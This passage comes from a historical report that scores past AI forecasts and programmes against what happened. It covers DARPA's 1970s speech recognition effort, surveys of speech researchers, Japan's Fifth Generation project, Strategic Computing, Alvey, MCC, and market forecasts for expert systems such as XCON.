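| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |

Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar, which posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard" for the others to build on. Its 9% error rate would pass, but it comes from two errors in 22 sentences, and Reddy gives 16% for the same grammar on about 100 sentences. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") came from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and the last system from the System Development Corporation. The Stanford Research Institute also had a system but ran it only with simulated sound recognition.

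### How Harpy made the problem smaller

*The Harpy speech recognition system* (Lowerre, 1976) describes a program that Lowerre designed after comparing two earlier ones from his university. Harpy stored the sentences a user was allowed to say as routes through a single network. A compiler first turned the grammar into a map of words, in which "please" might lead to "help" or "show", and "show" to "me" or "us". It then replaced each word with a diagram of its possible pronunciations and adjusted the sounds where words met. The finished network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to compile.

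Harpy cut speech into short segments and moved through the network from left to right, scoring how well each route matched the sound so far. It dropped any route that fell too far behind the best one, a method called beam search. It therefore kept more routes when the sound was ambiguous than when one route was clearly ahead. It typically had to compare only about 3% of the network's points with the sound.

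The network made the target reachable by ruling out nearly everything a person might say. The test sentences averaged seven words. If any of the 1,011 words could follow any other, there would be 1,011⁷, or about 10²¹, possible seven-word sentences. The network allowed about 33 choices at each step, which leaves 33⁷, or about 4 × 10¹⁰, some 25 billion times fewer.

The same restriction limited Harpy's use. If a request was not in the network, Harpy could at best pick the permitted sentence that sounded most like it. A larger language required a larger network, and Reddy acknowledged that the method needed a lot of memory and did not extend easily beyond 10,000 words, the vocabulary Roberts had originally wanted. He thought better use of disk storage would solve this. Processing a sentence cost about $5.

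Harpy also had trouble with new speakers. In a separate test on strings of digits, it got 2% of the digits wrong after training on each speaker. With general settings and 20 speakers, ten of them new, the error rate was 7%, and over the telephone it reached 11%. If errors are independent, Harpy would get a whole seven-digit telephone number right 87% of the time at a 2% error rate, 60% at 7% and 44% at 11%.

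The specification was flawed because it set the number of words a system had to handle but not the number of sentences, so a team that kept its grammar narrow had a much better chance of meeting the target. HWIM had about the same vocabulary as Harpy, but users could ask it about travel in fairly natural English, such as the round-trip fare to Chicago, and at each step it had to choose among six times as many words as Harpy did. HWIM was closer to what Roberts had wanted, but it misunderstood more than half of what people said to it.

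### Why the funding stopped

DARPA ended the programme in 1976 and did not fund the second five years. The National Research Council traces the decision to a dispute over the tests. Nobody had fully worked out at the start how to test the systems, so people could disagree about whether Harpy's result counted, and some researchers and DARPA managers believed the programme had failed.

The Mansfield Amendment probably mattered as well. This 1969 law had restricted the military to research of direct use to it, so Roberts and his successors had to defend AI projects as useful to the military. That was hard to do for a program that answered a narrow set of database requests at $5 each, whatever its error rate.

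### Common tests and the return of statistics

DARPA began funding speech research on a large scale again in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluations in advance. With the National Bureau of Standards, the agency ran annual tests in which every team worked on the same material. The usual measure for recognition became the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

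A program that gets one word wrong and misses another in a ten-word sentence has a word error rate of 20%. The National Research Council credits the shared tests with spreading the best techniques quickly, though critics complained that the tests narrowed the range of approaches.

The hidden Markov model was the technique that spread. It treats speech as a chain of unseen states and calculates which chain most likely produced the sounds. James Baker had shown it in 1974 in a program called Dragon, one of the two that Lowerre studied, so the technique had come out of the programme that DARPA closed. James and Janet Baker later founded Dragon Systems, which in July 1997 released a dictation program that took continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. By then the brokerage Charles Schwab had, or was about to have, a telephone service that recognised the names of 13,000 securities in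 the main regional American accents.

Together these products roughly match what Roberts asked for. If he wanted it within the programme's five years, it came 21 years late, a time ratio of 5.2.

#### Scoring Pierce

Pierce gave no dates, but his forecast that general speech recognition was not coming soon held for 28 years, until continuous dictation went on sale. He was nearly as right about narrow uses. By 1979 an Exxon subsidiary had a system that collected spoken digits over the telephone, but Exxon left the business less than three years later.

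Pierce's claim of impossibility did worse. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their program, which could not hold a conversation, matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. Pierce was right that recognisers have to guess from context, and much of their improvement came from estimating which words are likely to follow which, as Harpy's network had done crudely. But those estimates came from counting words in large amounts of text and didn't require a native speaker's intelligence. He was also wrong that the research was yielding nothing, since hidden Markov models appeared within five years of his letter.

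### Researchers dating their own milestones

Specialists still disagreed in the 1990s about how far speech recognition had to go. Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, criticised two colleagues who thought steady improvement would close the gap with human listeners, and argued that the field needed a revolution in its thinking. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, reported remarkable progress over ten years but found that even minor noise severely reduced accuracy.

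*Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* (Schreiber, 2006) quotes a bolder prediction from outside the DARPA program. In October 1997, Gates said that within ten years speech recognition would be "perfected" well enough to be a standard part of the interface. If the launch of Apple's Siri in 2011 counts as making it standard, this took 14 years instead of ten, a ratio of 1.4. If "perfected" means free of serious errors, it took longer.

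Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield began a more systematic record in the same year. He gave attendees at a speech recognition workshop twelve statements and asked them to say when each would come true, or to answer "never". The results were so negative that the attendees agreed not to publish them, fearing the effect on funding agencies. The results appeared only after a second survey, in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005). Published forecasts from people who depend on grants may therefore be more hopeful than their private ones.

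The table shows the median date for five of the statements, as reported in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023).

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Most automatic telephone services accept speech | 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
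| Accuracy equals the average human transcriber's | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A ten-minute phone chat with a machine passes as human | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |

Across the twelve original statements, the median expected date moved from 2010 in the 1997 survey to 2028 in the 2009 survey, a shift of 18 years in 12. By the 2021 survey it had moved only two more years, to 2030, and the share of "never" answers had fallen from 28% to 2%. Only 21 people answered in 2021, compared with 127 in 2009, so the size of that change is uncertain.

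If the 2021 answers give the correct dates for the first three events, the 1997 medians were 20, 19 and 15 years too early, with ratios of 7.7, 4.8 and 2.5. The 2021 answers are also opinions, and the one for dictation looks late. Microsoft built dictation into Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007, and using that date would cut the ratio for dictation from 7.7 to 3.3. Respondents may have been thinking of when people would use it.

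Whether people used speech technology often depended on something other than accuracy. In 1997 the median respondent expected that by 2007 people would normally book flights by talking to a machine. By 2015, 41% said this would never happen, because passengers preferred to book on the web. Kurzweil had predicted that people would create most text by dictation by 2009, but the median respondent in 2021 expected this in 2050. One respondent quoted in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) blamed users, saying they are often not skilled at putting their thoughts into clear, precise speech.

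Whether machines have matched human transcribers is still disputed. If Microsoft's 2016 result counts, they did so four years before the median date forecast in 1997, but respondents in 2021 still expected it to be nine years away. They may have had harder recordings in mind, since several respondents in 2015 had named overlapping speakers and competing noise as unsolved problems.

The researchers underestimated how soon their own methods would be replaced. In 2003, 41% said that most recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models, and the median date was 2040. By 2021 nobody said never, and the median was 2025, because neural networks were taking over. The researchers may also have been too cautious about when a computer could pass as human in a ten-minute telephone chat, which 30% of them in 1997 thought would never happen. GPT-5 passed as human in typed conversation in Jones and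 Bergen's fifteen-minute games, although a telephone call also needs a convincing voice and quick replies. If a computer passes by telephone by 2030, the 1997 median will have been 20 years too late.

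## Scoring Japan's Fifth Generation and the Western programmes goal by goal

In October 1981, five years after DARPA closed its speech programme, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in Tokyo. Speech recognition was only one of the 27 projects in the plan. In 1982 MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, to carry it out. The name came from the habit of numbering computer generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes in the first to very dense chips in the fourth. Within two years the United States and Britain had announced large programmes of their own.

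Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that none of these projects met its ambitious goals. Judging a whole programme at once, like judging Kurzweil's whole book at once, hides which parts succeeded and which failed. A programme can reach an engineering target and miss a commercial one, and newspapers may expect things its planners never promised.

### What the planners promised

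MITI's core goal was a prototype computer with a thousand processors that would carry out between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* by Kahaner (1993), who reported on Japanese computing for the US Navy. The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the complete prototype. MITI later added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvement.

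The 1981 plan also covered what such machines would do. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, went through it project by project in 1984 and copied out the numbers:

- a translation system with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, leaving the rest to people, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation
- a typewriter that took dictation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words
- a question-answering system with 5,000 words and 10,000 inference rules
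- a store of 100,000 pictures that could find any one of them within a tenth of a second
- a program that played the board game Go at the first amateur grade
- chips with ten million transistors by 1990

The planners also wrote that the machines' intelligence would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being". Their chairman, Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, published this with the rest of the plan, so it counts as an official goal rather than press exaggeration.

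Gaines thought most of the goals on the list were modest. He called the targets for translation, question answering and speech not very demanding "at the current state of the art", citing the DARPA speech teams, who he said had comfortably met their goals. He treated Harpy's success on a narrow grammar as evidence about dictation.

### Logic programming and the unit of speed

The project took its unit of speed from logic programming. A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by building a proof from them. Suppose the facts are that Anna is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Clara, and the rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. A user asks who Clara's grandparent is. The computer matches the question with the rule's conclusion, which sets Z to Clara and leaves two conditions to prove. It matches the first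 with the fact about Anna and Ben, which sets X to Anna and Y to Ben, and the second with the fact about Ben and Clara. If a match leads nowhere, the computer goes back and tries another. Each successful match is one logical inference, so this proof takes three.

ICOT began with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, and hoped to speed it up by spreading the work over many processors. Processors can easily try alternative rules at the same time, but dividing the conditions of a single rule among them is harder, because they have to agree on the value of any variable the conditions share. Prolog had no good way to express this cooperation, so ICOT's Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler language, which became the basis of the project's language, KL1. When several rules match, a KL1 program commits to one and discards the others. This makes a thousand processors much easier to coordinate,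 but the programmer has to write the search through alternatives that Prolog does automatically.

### The state of the goals in 1992

*The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993), an evaluation for American readers, put the speed at 150 million LIPS, within the planned range, and called KL1 an excellent system for programming parallel machines. But ICOT had built its applications only as demonstrations, and none were in everyday use.

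ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, written in 1992, claims the most powerful symbol processing in the world. It also describes a parallel operating system called PIMOS, a knowledge-base system called Quixote, and prototypes for legal reasoning and for generating programs. It mentions no translator, dictation machine or vision system.

The table measures the goals from the announcement in 1981. All except the chips were due in 1992. The later dates for speech and translation mark when continuous dictation went on sale and when neural translation became usable.

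| Goal of 1981 | State in 1992 | Met | Delay | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 150 million | 1992 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Logic language for parallel machines | KL1 | by 1992 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ten million transistors on a processor chip | about 3 million | 1998 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Dictation, 10,000 words | not on ICOT's list | 1997 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Go at first amateur grade | far off | about 2009 | 17 | 2.5 |
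| Translation, 100,000 words, 90% accuracy | not on ICOT's list | 2016 | 24 | 3.2 |
| Intelligence matching a person's | far off | disputed in 2026 | at least 34 | at least 4.1 |

Two of these rows are debatable. Memory chips passed ten million transistors in about 1991, so counting them would make that forecast almost exact. The translation goal was 90% accuracy with a person correcting the rest, which is easier than unedited translation, so a lenient scorer could say it was met before 2016.

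The thousand-processor goal is a borderline case. MITI had asked for one prototype with a thousand processors. ICOT wrote of "about 1,000 processors in total", but that total covers several machines, the largest of which had 512.

The project's score also depends on which year's statement of its goals is used. By 1989 ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was telling reporters that the main goal was parallel processing and its programming, not language comprehension. Kahaner took the goals from Koichi Furukawa, a professor who had worked on the project, and Furukawa's 1993 summary lists the thousand processors and the speed but no dictation or translation. Judged by that summary, the project succeeded. This report scores it against the 1981 goals, just as it holds individual forecasters to what they said at the time. ICOT's engineers can fairly reply that they took on only part of the 1981 list,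 so the misses count against the plan that MITI presented to the world.

### What the newspapers expected

The press remembered the promise of a talking computer. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described a "multibillion-dollar" effort to build a computer that could "think, talk and respond to voice commands", and noted that the machine on show near Chicago, which was the size of two refrigerators, didn't talk. The expectation had some basis, since speech was in the plan. At the start of the final stage, the trade publication Tech Monitor was still reporting that the prototype would interpret human speech and run 500 times as fast as the best conventional mainframes.

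The same newspaper article quoted an analyst, Chris Mead, who complained that Japan had promised a thousand processors and produced 64. He judged the forecast three years early, because the plan left the full prototype to the last stage. In 1992 ICOT did have about a thousand processors, though not in a single machine.

The description "multibillion-dollar" was wrong by a wide margin. The budget came to about 54 billion yen over eleven years, all from MITI. This was a little over half of the seed money announced in 1981, which the American magazine *Creative Computing* (1984) gave as about $450 million, or some 99 billion yen at the 1981 rate of about 220 yen to the dollar. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts the 54 billion yen to $416.54 million, which implies 130 yen to the dollar. The two dollar figures are close because the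 yen had risen.

### Why ordinary processors overtook the special machines

ICOT designed its own hardware because conventional processors ran logic programs slowly. Its first machine ran at about 30,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS) in December 1983. The machine used 8 bits of every 40 to label the type of data in the other 32, so that it could check types and match terms quickly.

A special design like this gave a one-off gain, while ordinary chips kept improving. Furukawa found that the sequential speed of ICOT's processors quadrupled every three years, and this came largely from advances in chip-making that every manufacturer shared. If special circuits made logic programs run four times as fast as on an ordinary chip of the same year, an ordinary chip designed three years later would catch up, and one stage of the project lasted about three years. Intel and its competitors could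 also spread the cost of each new design over millions of customers, whereas ICOT's machines had a few hundred users.

Better software reduced the gain further. In 1990 Peter Van Roy, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, showed that a compiler could analyse a Prolog program closely enough to make it run on a standard processor about as fast as a comparable C program, at least on small tests.

ICOT's parallel machines reached 150 million LIPS, 5,000 times the speed of the 1983 machine, but most of that gain came from using 512 to 1,000 processors. Each processor ran only five to ten times as fast as the 1983 machine, over nine years in which sequential speeds rose much faster. Running KL1 in parallel used up the rest of the gain from faster chips.

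The special hardware also limited who could use ICOT's work. Other researchers could download much of the KL1 software for free, but they needed an ICOT machine to run large programs. MITI paid for two more years of work from 1993, mainly to rewrite the system for ordinary Unix computers. By then, ICOT was treating its own hardware as an obstacle to the spread of its software.

Gaines correctly argued that factories would soon make more chips than businesses could use, and that only consumers could absorb the surplus. He expected the fifth generation to be complete by 1988, with knowledge processing cheap and widely available. He also thought consumers would not buy computers in large enough numbers until the machines could understand speech and ordinary language. Instead, people bought personal computers with windows and a mouse, and their purchases funded the processors that made ICOT's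 machines unnecessary.

### The case for the defence

The project's defenders point to research and training. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that MITI wanted to fund basic research that would benefit the international community. If they are right, the lack of products should not count as a failure.

Early evidence supports half of this by showing that the defenders did not invent the scientific goal afterwards. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, found that his own account of the project from ten years earlier listed national prestige and original research among its aims, as an answer to the accusation that Japan only exploited imported knowledge. In a 1983 review for the magazine Reason, John McCarthy also described the project as an attempt to break the habit of copying.

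Competitiveness was a goal of the project from the start, alongside science. Creative Computing quoted the Japanese planners as saying that the project would foster technology for their own computer industry and "will also provide our country with bargaining power". Feigenbaum and Shrobe's evidence indicates that the project did poorly on this goal. The computer manufacturers, who had lent ICOT its staff, became disenchanted because the project produced no stream of applications that customers wanted and tied them to a language outside the mainstream.

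The project did well on the scientific goal. Stickel's *Report on ICOT* (1992) describes how ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, settled open problems in mathematics. It solved one in three hours on 256 processors, where a single processor of the same power would have needed a month. That is a speed-up of about 240, or over 90% of the maximum for 256 processors. Most parallel programs of the time did far worse. The problems were specialised, like the group axioms that McCune was studying with Otter in the same years. Stickel also cautioned that ICOT had only just finished its largest machines, so there had been little chance to evaluate them.

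Training engineers brought real gains, but no one seems to have measured them. About 100 young engineers worked at ICOT, most of them on loan from manufacturers for around three years. An outside assessment from 1992, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, predicted that they would take a research culture back to their companies, and found that Japanese scientists were far better connected internationally than in 1981. It also criticised MITI for running basic research like industrial development, with phases, milestones and hardware fixed years in advance. Scoring the training would require comparing what these engineers did afterwards with what similar engineers who stayed at their companies did.

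Most of the favourable assessments came from people with a stake in logic programming. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism, but he worked on automated deduction. Shapiro's own language had influenced KL1. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, disclosed having spent a year at ICOT on a grant for visitors. Their technical judgements deserve respect because they knew the work better than anybody else, but their stake made them poor judges of whether MITI should have chosen logic programming. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, addressed that question, arguing that there had been no alternative in 1982, when neural networks were "a good seven years away". He called the project a major success but conceded that its estimates for speech had been over-ambitious.

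His defence of the choice is only partly convincing. Nobody in 1982 could have trained a useful neural network for translation, so choosing neural networks would have failed too. But hidden Markov models were already a better method for speech, the goal that Treleaven singles out as over-ambitious.

### The warning to the West

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983. They warned that Japan was about to build intelligent machines for the 1990s and that the United States would lose its lead in computing if it did not respond. In the version that Creative Computing printed, they wrote that success would bring Japan "leverage over all kinds of industries, at home and abroad".

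The warning was wrong if read as an unconditional forecast that Japan would take the lead. Ten years later, American companies dominated processors and packaged software, and Japan's manufacturers were losing interest in ICOT's machines. But much of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's argument was conditional. Their claim about leverage depended on the project succeeding, and it remains untested because Japan never built the intelligent machines.

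A warning can also prevent what it predicts, just as ALPAC's forecast about translation may have helped to make itself true. There is little evidence that the book roused the Americans in time, though, because the special machines lost to commercial microprocessors, which Intel and others would have kept improving without any government AI programme.

To check his warning, Feigenbaum led a panel that visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 and published its findings in *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993). Presenting the findings in San Francisco in 1994, he said that Japanese companies had mastered expert systems and "just do it without endless analysis and discussion". According to the Stanford University News Service, his example was Sekisui, which had invested about $3.5 million in the technology and estimated that it was saving about $8 million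 a year. This is a partial success for a looser version of the warning, that Japan would be good at using AI. It owed little to the Fifth Generation, since ICOT's own applications never left the demonstration stage. Feigenbaum deserves credit for reporting, with Shrobe, the evidence that his larger fear had not come true.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. The agency planned to spend $600 million in the first five years and had spent about $1 billion by 1993. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) traces the plan mainly to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He wanted chips, computer architecture and AI software to advance together, and Japan's announcement helped the agency sell the idea to Congress. DARPA attached three military applications to the research, partly to show what the money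 was for.

The autonomous land vehicle was to drive itself along roads and then across open country, in a series of increasingly hard demonstrations. Martin Marietta built it near Denver on an eight-wheeled chassis. By 1987 it could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour and steer around obstacles, and that year it crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at about 3 kilometres an hour. Its vision program had trouble with shadows and changes of light. The early demonstrations were roughly on schedule, but the vehicle was far from useful to an army, and DARPA wound the project down in 1988. If the ten-year programme set a due date of 1993 for driving across country, the desert race of 2005 came 12 years late, a time ratio of 2.2.

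The Pilot's Associate was a set of expert systems to help the pilot of a single-seat fighter assess threats, plan a route and notice faults. Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas got versions running in flight simulators by the early 1990s, but none entered service in a fighter.

Battle management did better, because the job was mostly office work. The navy's Pacific Fleet headquarters used an expert system called FRESH, which tracked ships' readiness and suggested replacements when one dropped out. FRESH did much less than the plan envisioned, which was a system that would predict an enemy's moves and advise an admiral during combat.

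Some of the programme's best results came from outside its three applications. It paid for the speech research that DARPA resumed in 1984, including Sphinx, Kai-Fu Lee's system at Carnegie Mellon. In 1988 Sphinx recognised 96% of words from speakers it had not been trained on, using a vocabulary of 997 words and a restrictive grammar. Without the grammar it recognised 71%. DARPA's planning research also led to DART, a program that scheduled the transport of troops and supplies during the Gulf War of 1991. The agency later claimed that DART had repaid everything it had spent on AI in thirty years. DARPA needed to justify that spending, which is a reason to doubt the claim, but the military did use DART, unlike the pilot's associate.

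Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative produced significant technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence. They blame much of this on a failure to connect the parts. Planners assumed that new chips would go into new machines, which would run new software, but each group worked to its own timetable and used whatever was available.

### Alvey and MCC

Britain's Alvey programme was named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it. It ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and companies the rest. It restored much of the support that British AI had lost after the Lighthill report of 1973. Its planners wanted companies and universities to work together on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and the human interface, rather than on a single machine, to make the British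 industry more competitive.

Alvey's technical results were respectable. British companies met a target by developing chip processes with features about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and researchers produced a computer grammar of English that others used for years. The larger demonstration projects included a word processor that took dictation and a system to advise on welfare benefits, but neither became a widely used product. A 1991 evaluation for the government, led by Ken Guy and Luke Georghiou, found that the programme had got companies and universities to cooperate but had not made the industry competitive. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

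Companies, not the government, paid for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). William Norris of Control Data, an American computer maker, organised it in 1982, and ten companies founded it. Its director was Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former intelligence chief. The textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes presents MCC as a response to Japan, though Norris had been arguing for shared research before the Tokyo conference. MCC was based in Austin, Texas, and spent about $60 million a year in the mid-1980s. It aimed to make programmers many times more productive, speed up chip design, improve the packaging that connects chips, and develop new computer architectures over ten years, including AI. Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge, began there.

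MCC's members used some of its packaging and design work. The computer maker NCR, for example, used MCC's tools to build an expert system for checking chip designs. The promised leap in programmers' productivity did not happen. The research was planned over ten years, but members wanted results they could use in the next year's products. Several left, and in 2000 the board voted to close the consortium. MCC published few measurable targets, so it is hard to score in more detail. Its members could judge it by whether it was worth continuing to fund, and enough of them kept paying for about 15 years.

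### Which kinds of goal came true

| Kind of goal | Japan | Strategic Computing | Alvey | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance | met | parallel machines built | chip process met | packaging used by members |
| Tools for specialists | met (KL1) | met (Sphinx, planning programs) | partly (grammar, software tools) | partly (design tools) |
| Machines that see, listen or translate in ordinary conditions | missed | missed | missed | not a main goal |
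| Industrial or military advantage | missed | partly (DART, FRESH) | missed | doubtful |

The programmes mostly met goals that the builders could test in their own laboratories, and mostly missed those that depended on the variety of the outside world or on customers. For the LIPS target, ICOT chose the unit, wrote the test programs and designed the machine, so nothing outside the institute could prevent it from reaching 150 million. Harpy's developers had the same advantage in 1976, since they chose the permitted sentences. For dictation, ICOT would have had to handle whatever people chose to say.

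A less flattering explanation is that planners tend to set precise numbers for things they already know how to do. Gordon Moore's trend was well known by 1981, so a planner who expected chips to improve steadily could promise faster machines with some confidence. But the planners of 1981 also set precise numbers for translation and Go, which makes it easy to score those goals as missed by 24 and 17 years respectively.

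Four programmes are a small sample, and they were not independent, since three of them borrowed from the Japanese plan and hired from the same small field. The comparison also favours programmes that published fewer goals. MCC's modest record looks better than it should because its companies promised little in public, and Japan's looks worse because Moto-oka's committee published targets for everything, down to the strength of a Go program.

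## Checking the market and cost forecasts for expert systems and Cyc

While governments paid to develop machines that might see and listen in the 1990s, companies were already selling expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task. In the 1980s, market researchers forecast how much money these programs would earn. Cyc, the common-sense project that began at MCC, came with estimates of how many rules and how much labour it would need. How these forecasts score depends on who counted the dollars and person-years and what they included.

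### DEC's configuration program

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built its VAX computers to order, and a typical one had about 90 components. In 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon began writing R1, which DEC called XCON, to check the orders. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program took a purchase order, made any additions or substitutions the order needed, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together.

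Three invented rules, much simpler than the real ones, show how it reasoned:

- If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
- If a circuit board has no free slot, add an expansion box.
- If the boxes draw more power than the supply provides, add a power supply.

Suppose a customer orders an extra disk drive for a computer whose slots are full. The program adds a controller. The controller is a circuit board and needs a slot, so the program adds an expansion box. The box draws power that the computer can't spare, so the program adds a power supply. Then no rule applies, and the program stops. Nobody wrote a rule saying that this disk drive needs a power supply. The program's rules were specific enough to lead to a single acceptable answer. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, stresses that it did not try out many configurations and reject the bad ones.

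DEC had already failed to configure its computer orders with a conventional program. It put R1 into regular use in January 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a university teaching page, reports that by 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving $25 million a year. Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, gives $40 million for 1986. Spread evenly over six years, 80,000 orders is about 13,000 a year, so the two figures imply savings of roughly $1,900 and $3,000 an order. Both are plausible for such expensive machines, but neither source explains how the saving was calculated or whether it subtracts the cost of keeping the program up to date.

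That cost was considerable because DEC kept launching products, and each one needed new rules that could interfere with old ones. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a review from 1989, cites a 1987 paper by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen on the problems of a very large collection of rules. The program had about 6,200 rules at the time, and about half of them changed every year, or some 12 every working day. DEC eventually had to pay for an expensive rewrite.

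### What the market forecasts counted

In 1983, the consultancy International Resource Development forecast that revenue from all AI hardware, software and services would grow from $70 million that year to $8 billion within ten years, or about 61% a year. One of its researchers added that better diagnosis by AI might leave hospitals half empty, though not soon. Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, copied a magazine's summary of the forecast to an online discussion group.

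*Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), from the market research firm INPUT, gave a more modest forecast with more careful definitions. It forecast that users' spending on software and services for expert systems, AI programming languages, speech understanding and programs that understand typed English would grow from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. Professional services, meaning people hired to build the systems, made up more than half of the total in both years. INPUT got its information mainly by interviewing companies that sold AI, and from newspapers, periodicals and government reports.

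INPUT's advice to buyers that same year had a very different tone. *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) found few practical applications and reported that "excessive maintenance is required". It told customers that expert systems would be costly and that "they may not work, and you may not know it". The two reports don't strictly contradict each other, because customers can spend a lot on products that disappoint them, but growth of 50% a year for five years requires repeat customers.

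The best later count comes from a US Commerce Department survey done for Congress. *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put the world market at about $900 million in 1993 and North America's share at roughly $600 million. Both figures include programs that companies and government agencies built for themselves.

| Forecast | Due | Amount | Later count | Forecast ÷ count |
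|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development, 1983: all AI | 1993 | $8 billion | $900 million, world, 1993 | 8.9 |
| INPUT, 1985: AI software and services | 1990 | $885 million | $600 million, North America, 1993 | 1.5 |
| INPUT: AI in Europe | 1991 | $800 million | $300 million, all outside North America, 1993 | 2.7 |

The European figure is from INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence European Market Opportunities*. The comparison favors INPUT, because the market had two or three more years to grow and the later count includes in-house work that no vendor sold. Vendors in North America took in slightly more than $200 million in 1993, so by that measure the $885 million was more than four times too high. If INPUT meant the whole world, however, the Commerce Department's total reached INPUT's figure about three years late.

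Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, mentions another forecast, of a $4 billion market for expert systems, and says the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller. Whether the $8 billion forecast from 1983 came true depends on the definition of the market. KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future* reports that the research firm BCC put the world AI market at $11.9 billion in 2002, because it included decision support systems, which help managers analyse data. INPUT had treated those as a separate market. On BCC's count, the forecast came true by 2002, at most nine years late, with a time ratio of no more than 1.9.

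Histories of the period also give market totals that cover more than expert systems. Russell and Norvig write that the AI industry was worth billions of dollars by 1988, a total that includes robots, vision systems and special hardware. A trade newsletter estimated that American makers of tools for building expert systems took in $87.8 million that year.

### A newsletter that graded itself

That newsletter published its forecasts every year and then checked them, which few forecasters did. Its editor, Paul Harmon, admitted in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990) that the method was "less than scientific". He asked vendors about their sales and customers about their purchases, then adjusted the numbers until they seemed consistent. In the published table, the projected total for 1990 is $10 million less than the sum of its parts. Ovum, a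 rival British firm, estimated figures about twice as high, which Harmon attributed to Ovum ignoring discounts. Estimates of the past year's market that differ this much are too imprecise to show that a forecast was 30% too high.

Harmon's forecasts for 1989, made only a year ahead, were too high for nearly everything he could count. He expected vendors to sell 7,000 medium-priced tools, but they sold about 4,500. He expected them to sell 400 tools for mainframes, but they sold 237.

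But Harmon graded eleven of his predictions, not including the sales forecasts, and marked eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. He marked as right his prediction that tools written in Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers, would "all but disappear" in 1989, along with the companies that made computers specially for running Lisp. By his own estimates, sales of Lisp tools rose from about 900 to 970, although he had also moved two more products into that category.

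He promised to be bolder for 1990, writing that "the AI winter is over" and that he expected 1991 and 1992 to be better still, with mainframe tool vendors leading. The Commerce Department found that the mainframe business collapsed instead. The vendors it surveyed lost about $11 million on revenue of $224 million between 1989 and 1992. Four other vendors with public accounts lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993.

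Tech Monitor had earlier reported that Teknowledge, one of the best-known firms, had lost $6.7 million in a quarter on sales of $3.8 million and was dismissing 60 of its 200 employees. Even so, the foreword to Feigenbaum's *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988) predicted that most current uses of personal computers would look like "small potatoes" beside AI in twenty years, perhaps ten. In 2008 people still used their computers mainly for writing, calculating and communicating, and expert systems were a small business.

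### How many systems lasted

Revenue measures what companies bought, but most of the promised benefit depended on continued use. Gill traced a subset of the commercial expert systems in a 1987 catalogue and asked by telephone what had become of each by 1992. About a third were thriving. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

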